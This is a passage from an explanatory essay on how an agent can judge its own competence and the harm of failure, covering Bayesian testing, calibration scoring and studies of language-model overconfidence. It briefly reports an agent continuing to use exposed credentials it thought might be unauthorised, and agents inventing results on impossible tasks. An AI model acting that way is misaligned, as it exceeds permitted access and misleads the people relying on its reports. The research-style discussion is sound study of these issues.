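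Other evidence, such as a good record with similar work, may not make up the difference. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method of building software that had succeeded on all n of its past projects. Starting from a uniform prior, its chance of succeeding on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is far from certainty when n is small. They thought even this was probably optimistic, because nobody had a good measure of how similar a new project was to the old ones.

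Backups usually help less than one would expect. If a repair and a safety device each fail one time in ten, they fail together one time in a hundred only if their failures are independent. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, using several separately written versions of the same program improved reliability by much less than independence would imply, partly because inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surrounding system so that no single component has to be nearly perfect. British nuclear guidelines, for example, never allowed designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The operator could likewise install a separate shut-off system to limit the damage from a failed repair, which would lower L and therefore the competence it has to demonstrate.

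### Starting from partial knowledge

When tests produce few or no failures, the prior can determine the result. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that a complete prior distribution often contains assumptions that nobody has justified. It instead uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the prior knowledge they can defend and then uses whichever distribution consistent with that knowledge gives the least favourable conclusion.

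Suppose the operator can justify 90% confidence that its competence is at least 0.98, and can say nothing more. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 0.98 and the other 10% just under the threshold of 20/21, where an inadequate operator is hardest to distinguish from a good one. After n clean trials, the odds that the operator is above the threshold are

(0.9 × 0.98^n) / (0.1 × (20/21)^n).

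These odds pass 19 to 1, or 95%, after 27 trials, fewer than half of the 62 that the inspector required. But if the operator can justify only 50% confidence, it needs 103 trials. Treating weak prior knowledge this cautiously leads to more testing than the inspector's method, which uses no prior.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that conservative inference could reduce the testing needed for self-driving cars to a feasible amount if confidence is already fairly high. A newly capable agent is seldom in that position, so the method may mainly help it see how much of its conclusion depends on prior confidence that it would have to defend.

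A cautious agent can also build confidence while it works. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, which ties each stage of a vehicle's deployment to a conservative bound on its chance of running without failure for a limited period ahead. Exposure stays small at first, and safe operation improves the bound. The early stages still carry risk, so the method limits the harm a wrong estimate can do but doesn't eliminate it.

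### Trials that are easier than real use

These calculations assume that a trial has the same chance of success as a real attempt. Suppose that three-quarters of live repairs happen while the process is steady, where the operator succeeds 98% of the time, and a quarter while it is unstable, where the operator succeeds 66% of the time. The operator's overall competence is 0.90. If the rig imitates only steady conditions, the operator has a 68% chance of 19 clean trials, instead of the 14% it would have if the trials matched live repairs. More trials on the same rig would make the operator more confident that its competence is near 0.98.

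The operator may not notice the difference, because repairs are often easy in the conditions that are easy to reproduce. Littlewood and Strigini emphasise that software tests predict reliability only if the test inputs are statistically representative of real use, and that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Engineers can test a mechanical part under more stress than it will ever meet and infer that it will survive ordinary use. This inference is weaker for software, which tends to fail on particular combinations of events and not simply under a heavier load. A live repair can probably fail in both ways. Practising at higher pressure would help with failures under load, but it might never produce the unusual combination of valve positions that causes trouble.

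Supervision can make trials easier too, as it does for student pilots. Developers of self-driving cars almost always test them with a trained person ready to take over. According to Kalra and Paddock, developers can study each intervention to work out whether the car would have crashed without it. An operator who rehearses beside an expert should review each rescue the same way, and count it as a failure if the repair would have failed without it. The count then depends partly on judgment, and the operator has a stake in the result.

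Trials may also provide less evidence than their number suggests. The beta-binomial update treats every trial as independent once p is known, but 19 rehearsals on one afternoon share the same weather, equipment and state of mind. If they must all succeed or all fail together, 19 successes count as only one, which raises the mean of a uniform prior from 1/2 to 2/3. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this problem by having the assessor state how confident they are that successive runs are positively or negatively dependent. The operator can reduce the problem by spreading its rehearsals over different days and conditions.

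### An ability that changes during testing

Suppose the operator fails its fifth rehearsal, finds the cause and changes its procedure. If the change made no difference, the failure still counts, and from a uniform prior the operator needs 39 successes in all. If the change in effect created a new ability, the operator should restart the count and needs 19 successes from that point. Restarting is tempting and open to abuse. An operator with a competence of 0.90 that restarts after every failure without improving will still eventually achieve 19 successes in a row. On average, this will take about 64 trials, including six or seven failures that it has explained away.

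Restarting isn't always cautious either, since a change can make things worse. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad correction to a program can introduce a new fault of any size, so an assessor can't assume that the program is at least as reliable as before. The only way they saw to gain high confidence in a correction was to run the program for a long time afterwards without failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* summarises later work on self-driving cars that allows an assessor to carry over some evidence from before a change. One version of the argument requires assuming that the change was an improvement.

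Improvement also tends to slow down. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose engineers tried to correct a fault after each failure. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later correction prevents fewer failures. An operator that improved quickly during its first ten rehearsals therefore has little reason to expect the same progress from the next ten.

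### Crediting outcomes to the wrong cause

Whether a repair succeeds depends partly on the operator's skill and partly on luck, such as whether the fault was about to clear by itself or a replacement part was defective. If the operator credits every success to its own skill but dismisses six in ten of its failures as bad luck, its record will settle at 90 successes and 4 failures for every 100 attempts. That is a success rate of 0.957, just above the threshold, although its true competence is 0.90. Further testing will not correct the error, because the operator will keep dismissing failures in the same way.

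Economists call this habit biased self-attribution, and several have used it to explain lasting overconfidence. But an agent can drift into misjudging itself even if it interprets every outcome correctly. Lemoine (2018), in *Rationally Misplaced Confidence*, a University of Arizona working paper, models an agent that repeatedly chooses how much effort to put into a task. Its reward is

reward = effort × ability + noise.

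The agent knows its effort, so it divides the reward by the effort to get a noisy estimate of its ability. It then uses Bayes's rule to combine this estimate with its earlier belief. Effort brings a larger reward when ability is high, so the agent tries harder when it believes its ability is high.

Suppose the agent believes that the amount of noise doesn't depend on effort. Dividing by a larger effort then shrinks the noise, so the agent learns more when it tries hard. In Lemoine's numerical example, the agent's ability is 20, and it starts with an estimate of exactly 20. If good luck raises the estimate to 24, the agent tries hard, gives the next reading a weight of 0.59, and on average comes back down to 21.6. If bad luck lowers the estimate to 16, the agent tries less hard, gives the next reading a weight of only 0.39, and on average recovers only to 17.6. The two results average 19.6,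 so the agent becomes underconfident on average because it corrects overconfidence faster than underconfidence.

The drift reverses if the agent believes that effort magnifies noise so much that the variance of the reward rises faster than the square of effort. The agent then learns less about its ability when it works harder. When it is overconfident, it works hard and so learns slowly from its disappointments, which leaves it overconfident on average.

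The agent can't predict the drift from what it knows. An observer who knows that the true ability is 20 can see that good and bad luck have unequal effects, but the agent must also allow for its true ability being higher or lower than its estimate. It will learn quickly if its ability is higher, because early successes will lead it to try harder, and slowly if its ability is lower. This difference in learning speed raises the average future estimate by exactly as much as the unequal effects of luck lower it.

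In the numerical example, the drift peaks at only about 2% of the agent's ability, at the second step, and falls to 40% of that peak by the tenth step and 4% by the hundredth. Lemoine presents a theory and proposes experiments to test it, so it isn't clear how much real misjudgment the theory explains. The effect could be larger when an agent can stop trying. An operator with a competence of 0.98 might start from a uniform prior and fail its first rehearsal. Its mean estimate of its competence would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, and if it then gave up, it would never find out how good it is. An overconfident operator carries on, so it is more likely to discover its error, though perhaps through a serious failure.

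The drift disappears in Lemoine's model if the agent commits to its effort levels in advance. The operator can do something similar by fixing the number and difficulty of its rehearsals before it starts, and completing them whatever happens. This doesn't solve the problem of an agent that is also unsure how hard its surroundings are. Lemoine describes a model by Hestermann and Yaouanq in which an initially overconfident agent reasonably credits its successes to ability and its failures to a harsh environment, and can stay overconfident for a long time. The agent needs a comparison that separates the two causes. The operator could leave some minor faults on the rig alone to see how many clear by themselves, or have an experienced colleague attempt the same repairs under the same conditions.

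### Whether an agent must fail in order to learn

Some writers on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, argue that no amount of intelligence would eliminate mistakes. They distinguish knowing facts from knowing how to do something, and hold that the second comes from trying and sometimes failing. Books shorten the process because they record what earlier people learned by trying, but no such record exists when an agent attempts something radically new. However able the agent becomes, there will always be harder tasks that it can attempt but not yet do reliably. These tasks can be called its incompetence gap. The writers conclude that this gap never closes, and that a very powerful agent could accidentally cause a catastrophe while attempting a task within it.

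An agent can learn that it is competent from successes alone, as the operator does when 19 clean trials raise its mean estimate of success from 0.50 to 0.952. To become more competent, it probably does need to make errors, but they can be small or happen where they do no harm, which is what the test rig is for. The claim that learning needs failure is therefore too strong, though it is more convincing for abilities that nobody can rehearse, because the first real attempt is then also the first trial.

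Critics reply that a sufficiently intelligent agent could work out most of what it needs from existing knowledge. It could learn how small parts of the world behave, build simulations from them, and predict how larger systems would behave without ever having tried to change them. These simulations might need little data, because the same few rules govern many identical parts. Good theory would then act as a strong prior in the beta distribution, and an agent with a justified prior of Beta(21, 1) could attempt a live repair without any trials.

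The disagreement is then about how often such a prior would be justified for a task unlike any before it. Like a test rig, a simulation can leave out a crucial interaction, and the agent may have no independent way to check. Even a proponent of simulation concedes that an agent couldn't simulate a more intelligent successor without in effect building it. But a task can be new in some respects and still depend almost entirely on well-understood parts. The argument doesn't establish how common each kind of task is, so it can't establish how often a very capable agent would fail.

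The claim that a harder task always remains is more secure, but the agent may not attempt that task. An agent that does repairs can keep to the ones it has mastered. Its mistakes become dangerous if it moves on to harder repairs as soon as it can, or if it can't tell where its reliable ability ends. An agent that recognises this limit may also become too cautious and turn down tasks it would have done well. In either case, the outcome depends on how accurately the agent can predict whether it will succeed at each task.

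## Measuring and correcting an agent's predictions of its own success

The operator can count its successful rehearsals to learn how often its repairs work, but the count won't show which repairs are likely to fail. To learn that, it has to state the probability that the repair will work before each rehearsal, then compare its predictions with the results. Researchers have made this comparison for many language models, because a model can attempt hundreds of tasks and a program can grade each one.

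### Scoring ten predictions

Suppose the operator rehearses ten different repairs. It gives five of them a 0.9 chance of success, and four succeed. It gives the other five a 0.7 chance, and two succeed. Its average estimate is 0.80 and its success rate is 0.60, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower scores are better. A success that the operator rated 0.9 adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, while a failure rated 0.9 adds 0.9² = 0.81. At a rating of 0.7, a success adds 0.09 and a failure 0.49. The ten squared differences total 2.50, so their average, the Brier score, is 0.25. An agent that knew nothing and answered 0.5 every time would also have scored 0.25.

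An agent that wants a low Brier score has no reason to exaggerate or to hedge. If the true chance of success is p and the agent states q, its expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The probability the agent states, q, doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second term is zero only when q = p, so an agent that is unsure of p does best to state its honest estimate. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Some natural-looking rules aren't proper, such as one that penalizes the absolute difference instead of its square. Under that rule, an agent with a 0.90 chance of success would expect a penalty of 0.18 for stating 0.90 but only 0.10 for claiming certainty.

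Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. An assessor sorts the predictions into groups with similar probabilities, finds the gap between each group's average prediction and its success rate, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The operator's gaps are 0.10 and 0.30, so its ECE is 0.20.

AUROC, the measure of discrimination, compares the estimate for every success with the estimate for every failure. The operator's six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The success had the higher estimate in 12 pairs, the lower in two, and the same in ten. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 17/24, or about 0.71.

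### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration replaces each probability an agent states with how often it has succeeded in the past after stating that probability. Based on its record, the operator should probably treat its 0.9 as 0.8 and its 0.7 as 0.4. The table compares the original predictions with the recalibrated ones, and with those of an agent that knows only the overall success rate and so gives every repair a 0.6 chance of success.

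| Predictions for the ten repairs | Average | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7, as stated | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4, recalibrated | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every repair | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |

Recalibration removed the overconfidence but did not change the AUROC, because it changed the numbers attached to the two groups of repairs without changing their order. It also could not separate two repairs to which the operator had given the same number. To do that, the operator would need to notice something new about the repairs.

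The agent that always answers 0.6 beats the operator's original predictions on both Brier score and ECE, but its answers are useless for choosing between repairs. Low calibration error is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge unless discrimination is also reported.

Recalibration also needs results, and a newly capable agent has few. Four successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, so the corrected figure of 0.8 is little more than a guess. The operator would need to know whether repairs rated 0.98 succeed more often than the action threshold of 0.952. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 62 trials without a failure, as before, but now only repairs rated 0.98 count toward them.

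### What self-knowledge is worth

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a forum post that preceded their paper, put a value on self-knowledge with a model of contract work. An agent receives offers of contracts and accepts those for which its self-estimate exceeds a cut-off T. Its average profit per contract offered is

profit = r × f × TPR − c × (1 − f) × FPR.

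Here r is the reward for success and c is the cost of failure, so they correspond to G and L. The agent can complete a share f of the contracts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those contracts that it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the rest that it accepts.

In the ten rehearsals, f was 0.6. If each success had scored 1 and each failure −1, the right cut-off would have been 0.5. The operator would have accepted all ten repairs based on its original estimates, and its average score over the ten would have been 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. After recalibration, it would have accepted only the five repairs it first rated 0.9, which include four of the six successes and one of the four failures. This would have raised its average over all ten to 0.6 × 4/6 − 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.30. With perfect knowledge of which repairs would work, it would have averaged 0.60.

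The researchers applied the model to the predictions and results of real language models. They set r and c to 1 and weighted the tasks so that each model could do half of them. An agent that believes its own estimates should then use a cut-off of 0.5. GPT-4.1's estimates were so high that it would have accepted every contract. Both rates would have been 1, for a profit of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as accepting contracts at random.

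The researchers then used GPT-4.1's actual results to find its most profitable cut-off, which was 0.97 and would have earned about 0.1. At these stakes, profit is half the difference between TPR and FPR, so even at this cut-off the model accepted contracts it could complete only about 20 percentage points more often than contracts it couldn't. An agent with perfect self-knowledge would have earned 0.5. Correcting GPT-4.1's overconfidence would therefore have recovered about a fifth of the possible profit, and earning the rest would have required the model to better distinguish the contracts it could complete from those it couldn't.

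The gain also depended on the mix of contracts. When models could complete nearly all of the contracts, or very few, even a well-chosen cut-off gave them no real advantage over accepting everything or declining everything. If an agent can complete nine contracts in ten, it should decline one only when a warning sign lowers the chance of success from 90% to below 50%, and an agent that is poor at telling which contracts it will fail seldom finds so clear a sign.

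The plant is a case of this kind, with much higher stakes. For the operator with a competence of 0.90, f is 0.9, r is 1 and c is 20. If it accepts every live repair, it earns 0.9 − 2.0 = −1.10, as before. Recalibration alone would lead it to decline every repair and earn 0. To do better, its acceptance rate for repairs that will work must be more than 20 × 0.1/0.9, or about 2.2, times its acceptance rate for repairs that will fail. If it learns warning signs that make it decline nine in ten of the repairs that would fail and half of those that would work, it earns 0.45 − 0.20 = +0.25 per repair offered, and about 98% of the repairs it makes succeed. Acting selectively can therefore be worthwhile for an agent that succeeds too rarely to act every time.

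### Learning from failed contracts

In the simplest of three experiments in their later paper, Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The models attempted the tasks separately. Every model was overconfident, even though the prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Most models were still better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate, so the results may understate how well the models could predict with time to think.

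The even-odds contract experiment discussed earlier tested whether experience helps. Each model worked through 512 sequences of nine contracts, one for every possible pattern of feasible and infeasible tasks. Feasible tasks were those that every model in the original set had solved, and infeasible tasks were those that every model had failed. The model could see its earlier contracts and their results, and the prompt told it to treat any failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence.

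GPT-4.1 barely changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first accepted far too many contracts, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, which is the right proportion. Its discrimination did not improve, but its profits rose because it had in effect raised its cut-off, as the researchers did for GPT-4.1 in the contract model. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, mostly for the same reason. Every model's average estimate was still above 0.5 at the ninth contract.

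Two tests support the finding that the models chose roughly rationally, given their inflated estimates. The researchers first grouped the contracts by how much money a model had, and looked in each group for a stated probability of success above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs reproduced nearly all of the choices. The researchers then used the cut-offs to estimate how much each model valued different amounts of money, and found that every model seemed to prefer more money to less. This second test could hardly have failed, since any cut-off between 0 and 1 implies that gaining and losing a dollar both matter to the model. The evidence for rationality is therefore that the models' choices consistently followed their stated probabilities, and it doesn't establish whether they used the right cut-offs.

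Risk aversion may not be the only reason that the cut-offs were generally above 0.5. The models were prompted to maximise profit, and a model that partly discounted its own stated confidence would behave like a risk-averse one. In either case, the caution protected the models from some effects of their overconfidence.

### Predictions during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents judge their chances of success better once they have started a task and can see how it is going. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. Ten models could each make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file, to repair each fault. The models estimated their chance of success after every call and again after submitting the repair.

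All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Early in a task they got better at telling successes from failures, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete. On tasks they would fail, their confidence rose slowly but kept rising, and by the later steps they were worse at telling the two apart than at the start. The final estimate was significantly better than the first at separating successes from failures for only four of the ten models. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

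Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found larger gaps with newer models. Kadavath and colleagues had shown in 2022 that language models can predict which factual questions they will answer correctly, and Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea to work that takes many steps. They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks need changes to several files. A separate copy of the same model, which could read the files but not run the code, estimated the chance of success before, during or after the attempt.

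Gemini 3 Pro completed 22% of the tasks. Copies of the model that reviewed its finished work estimated a 77% chance of success on average, and copies that saw only the task and the existing code estimated 99%. After the work, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% and achieved 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. Task difficulty probably explains some of the gap, since *Blind Spots* also found more overconfidence on harder tasks. A faulty test that rejects a correct repair would also widen the gap, because it records a failure no model could have predicted.

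Seeing the finished work seemed to make the models worse at telling successes from failures. AUROC was lower after the work than before it for all three models, falling from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude, though with only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case where the code failed, a copy that had seen only the task gave it a 45% chance of success and named the detail most likely to go wrong. A copy that saw the finished code found the logic sound and gave it 82%.

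Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at the three-quarter mark, below its true success rate of 27%. The estimates fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop was of little use in telling them apart. An agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have abandoned many tasks that would have succeeded.

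### Asking for faults

Kaddour and colleagues also told another copy of the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate, whereas the ordinary reviewer judged whether the work was correct. This instruction reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points for each of the three models. Gemini's average prediction fell to about 62%, still nearly three times its success rate. The share of failed tasks that had been given a 70% or higher chance of success fell from 72% to 45%.

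A reviewer that looks for faults could improve its estimates by finding real faults or just by lowering all its estimates. To separate these effects, the researchers compared how far the estimates fell on successful and failed attempts. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 0.11 on successes and 0.12 on failures, so searching for bugs barely helped it tell which attempts were bad. Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction that fits a smooth curve from stated probabilities to observed success rates, reduced the calibration error of its ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But the ordinary reviews had an AUROC of only 0.58, so the corrected estimates must nearly all lie close to the overall success rate of 35% and would be of little help in deciding which repairs to accept.

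For the other two models, the search for bugs probably did add information. Claude's estimates fell by 0.16 on failures and 0.08 on successes, and Gemini's fell by 0.18 and 0.05, although neither model's difference is statistically significant. In one example, an ordinary reviewer gave a failing one-line change an 85% chance of being correct because it matched the code around it. The reviewer looking for bugs traced the new data, found that a later step would drop it, and gave the change a 25% chance.

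A second opinion from a different model may help less than expected. The three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would succeed on 87% of tasks, but their shared prediction was right only 13% of the time. When they looked for bugs in finished work, they agreed on just 44% of tasks and were right about 38% of those. Agreement between overconfident models is poor evidence that they are right, since they may all be making the same mistake.

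The plant operator can use this method with little effort. Before each rehearsal, it can list the ways the repair might fail, then estimate the probability that the repair will succeed. Its record will show whether the list helps it tell good repairs from bad ones or only lowers every estimate by the same amount.

### Training confidence against final outcomes

Most methods for training a model's confidence reward it for being right about a single answer or step. That may not help an agent whose steps all look reasonable but don't complete the task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead trained an agent to predict the final outcome. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old language model, working in text-based simulations such as the household tasks of ALFWorld. It stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed with every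 action it took. During training, the agent made several attempts at each task and received rewards both for succeeding and for a good Brier score on every statement of confidence.

In ALFWorld, calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Its average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, while the share of steps from successful attempts was 0.057. That share is lower than the roughly 20% of attempts that succeeded because failed attempts contribute more steps. Like the agent that rated every repair at 0.6, a model could achieve most of the improvement without being able to tell one task from another.

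Discrimination also improved, though by less. For the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of early steps where the agent was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent still completed about as many tasks as before.

Hathidara then asked what the agent had learned to recognise. An agent can get a high AUROC by knowing which tasks are easy, by noticing that an attempt is going well, or by tracking how long it has been working, since successful attempts tend to end sooner. In a related experiment on recorded attempts, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached an AUROC of 0.79 in ALFWorld, against 0.68 for the trained agent's stated confidence. An agent may therefore score well over a whole attempt without foreseeing whether it will succeed.

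The improvement in ALFWorld came from recognising which tasks the agent was likely to complete. Before training, the agent's confidence at the first step barely predicted which attempts would succeed (AUROC 0.56). Training raised this to between 0.64 and 0.70, even though the agent had not yet received any response to its actions. But when the agent attempted the same task several times, training did not measurably improve its ability to predict which attempts would succeed. In a second simulation, TextWorld, it learned to do this in the first few steps, though the advantage disappeared over the attempt as a whole. Hathidara trained each version only once, and few tasks had both successful and failed attempts to compare, so he could have missed a modest effect.

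A newly capable agent must first decide whether to attempt a task, so recognising tasks is the more useful skill before it starts. Once the work is under way, recognising a bad attempt matters because stopping may still prevent the harm. The method also needs many attempts with known outcomes. Hathidara's agent could fail four times in five in a simulated kitchen without hurting anyone, but the operator would have to make most of its failed attempts on the rig.

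### Tasks that cannot succeed

Some tasks are impossible for any agent because something they require is missing. An agent that doesn't notice this will overestimate its chance of success even if it knows its own skill perfectly. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured whether an agent recognises such tasks and what it then does. Whether a task is possible is a different question from how likely a particular agent is to complete it.

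Chen and colleagues altered ordinary computer tasks so that no legitimate solution existed. In one task, the agent had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent, GPT-5.5, had instructions on how to abandon a task and give its reason. It identified the obstacle in 54 of the 64 impossible tasks (84%), but in only 26 (41%) it also abandoned the task in the prescribed way, for the right reason and without inventing a result. This standard is strict, so not every failure to meet it was a dangerous action. Still, the agent often had the knowledge it needed and didn't act on it. Chen and colleagues cite a case from OpenAI's account of the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent there acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

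This complicates the finding from the contract experiment that models' choices closely followed their estimates. In that experiment, each model gave its probability and its decision together, in reply to a direct offer. Nobody makes such an offer during a long task, so the agent has to interrupt its own work. Similarly, an operator halfway through a repair might correctly judge that it is about to fail and still carry on.

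Chen and colleagues then searched for better instructions and control software around the same model. On the tasks used in the search, the agent's strict score rose from 45% to 94%. On new tasks in a simulated shop, the score stayed at 25% after a search that rewarded only correct abstention, and the share of possible tasks that the agent completed fell from 59% to 28%. When the search also rewarded finishing possible tasks, that share stayed at 59%. Obstacles that appeared only after work began remained the hardest. The agent handled none of the 11 such obstacles in the new shop tasks correctly with any version of the software.

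A single neutral request to reconsider helps some agents in some settings, but not reliably. In the shop, it led the agent to correct 58% of its wrong judgments about whether a task was possible and to change only 2.5% of its right ones to wrong. In the computer tasks, where the researchers used a stricter measure after the request than before it, no wrong response became right and 13% of the acceptable ones no longer counted as acceptable.

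### Whether a capable agent would correct itself

*Tim Hua's Shortform* argues that overconfidence by early transformative AI (AI able to change society profoundly) is a neglected danger that could threaten humanity's survival. Even without bad intentions, such a system might build a superintelligence or design new institutions that seemed safe but turned out to be disastrous. Hua favours training AI systems to seek the truth as scientists do and using forecasting to measure progress, but worries that an AI's skill at forecasting may not carry over to judging its own work.

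Critics reply that an AI able to do so much damage would notice its overconfidence after a few mistakes and correct it, which is easy because it only has to lower its estimates. Building a superintelligence would also take a long research programme, and an agent that kept overrating its ideas would keep wasting effort on bad ones. The critics conclude that an agent competent enough to succeed is unlikely to be overconfident about everything. They accept that it could be overconfident in a field where it gets little feedback, but regard that as a different problem.

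Those who share Hua's worry answer that an agent can learn from its mistakes but do so poorly. They note that the most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated, because other abilities also bring success. The critics attribute this to selection. An agent might notice its overconfidence and be unable to remove it without damaging its other abilities. It also needs results from a suitable group of past tasks. These may be hard to collect, the agent may group its tasks badly, or it may never have checked its judgment in a field that suddenly becomes important. One participant estimated a chance of perhaps 30% that the first dangerous AI systems will learn from mistakes much less efficiently than people. Others add that developers don't always fix faults, even easy ones.

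Participants disagree partly about which systems matter. Some think that an AI capable of taking over the world would probably manage its own overconfidence, but that weaker systems could greatly affect what happens before such an AI exists.

An agent can notice a large error in its predictions sooner than a small one. If Gemini 3 Pro kept a record while predicting 77% success and achieving 22%, it would see about one success in its first five tasks, on average. One success or fewer would occur only about 1% of the time if 77% were correct, so the critics are right that a few experiences should be enough. The operator's error is much smaller, but at the plant's stakes it is still enough to make live repairs not worth the risk. If the operator states 0.98 and its competence is 0.90, it will average two failures in 20 repairs. Two or more failures would occur about 6% of the time even if 0.98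 were correct, so the operator could reasonably attribute them to bad luck.

The experiments with sequences of contracts bear most directly on the dispute because the models saw their own failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed only a few contracts to improve its decisions, which supports the critics. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, despite having the same evidence and a prompt that explained what it meant, which supports Hua. The very large gaps that Kaddour and colleagues found are less relevant because their agents never learned how earlier tasks had turned out. Hathidara's agent lost most of its overconfidence through training that a researcher designed, so the result is better evidence that developers can correct overconfidence than that agents will correct it unprompted.

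None of this settles what more capable systems would do. The critics expect future AI to keep learning from experience after training, whereas the models in the contract experiment could learn only from its nine contracts. The newest model in these experiments, GPT-5.5, dates from April 2026, and developers have released more capable models since. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5's judgment of whether tasks were possible, not its predictions of its own success.

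The critics' exception for fields with little feedback matters a great deal for a newly capable agent, because new and risky abilities are usually in such fields. The operator's estimate of 0.98 is perfectly calibrated on the rig, which imitates only steady conditions, so the operator can't learn from practice there that the estimate is eight points too high for live repairs as a whole. If it lowered every estimate by eight points as a precaution, it would rate repairs in steady conditions at 0.90 and turn them down, although each is worth +0.58. A uniform correction works well when the error is the same everywhere, but the operator's error is confined to unstable conditions, and it has to discover that before it can correct it.

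## Estimating the harm a failure could do

The threshold of 0.952 for live repairs depends on a harm of 20 per failure, which the operator has so far taken as given. Estimating that harm is usually harder than estimating the chance of success.

### Why harm is harder to estimate

The operator learns about its chance of success from every attempt, but it learns about harm only from failures. With a competence of 0.98, it would see about two failures in a hundred live repairs. Rehearsals don't help, because the rig is designed so that mistakes there do almost no harm. An agent that is skilled and practises safely therefore learns very little about how much harm its failures do.

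The failures an operator has seen may also be unrepresentative. If most failed repairs waste a batch of product but one in fifty wrecks the building, most of the harm comes from a kind of failure the operator has probably never seen.

A new ability creates ways to cause harm that its holder has not considered. The operator knows what the repair is meant to achieve because it chose the goal, but harm can occur anywhere the repair has effects. A pressure surge from a repaired valve might shut down a boiler that also heats a nearby hospital. The operator could not have learned of this connection from repairs during shutdowns, because the pipes were not under pressure. If the repair fixed the fault but caused such a surge, the operator should still count it as a failure.

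### Building up an estimate

The operator can start by listing the ways a repair might fail, including an entry for any it has missed. For each entry, it estimates what share of failures would be of that kind, puts an upper bound on the loss, and marks whether the loss would be irreversible. Multiplying each share by its loss and adding the results gives L.

| Kind of failure | Share of failures | Upper bound on loss | Reversible? | Contribution to L |
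|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled product | 80% | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Unplanned stop and restart | 15% | 20 | Yes | 3 |
| Ruined pressure vessel | 3% | 100 | No | 3 |
| Anything not listed | 2% | 500 | Assume not | 10 |
| All failures | 100% | | | 20 |

Half of the total comes from the row the operator knows least about. Without that row, the average loss would be about 10.2 and the threshold about 0.911, so an operator with a competence of 0.93 would wrongly go ahead.

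The best upper bounds come from physical limits, such as how much material a vessel holds or how many people work within reach of it. The operator might replace the 500 in the last row with the value of everything in the building. That bound would cover even an unforeseen fire, but it would leave out any harm at the hospital. The operator can also reduce the possible harm by lowering such a limit, for example by emptying the building before a repair.

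Irreversible losses need separate attention for two reasons. The operator can't wait for one to happen before correcting its estimate, and the loss includes whatever the plant could have done afterwards. The loss from a ruined vessel is its purchase price plus the production lost until a new one arrives. If the failure would close the plant for good, the loss includes all the plant's future output.

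The share of failures that the list misses is hard to judge, but records of similar work can help. Suppose the operator finds reports of 48 failed repairs on running equipment elsewhere, and its list would have covered all of them. Starting from a uniform prior, the chance that the list misses the next failure is 1/50, the 2% in the table. If the operator had only the five failures of the newcomers at other plants, and its list covered those, the chance would be 1/7, and the last row alone would contribute about 71 to L.

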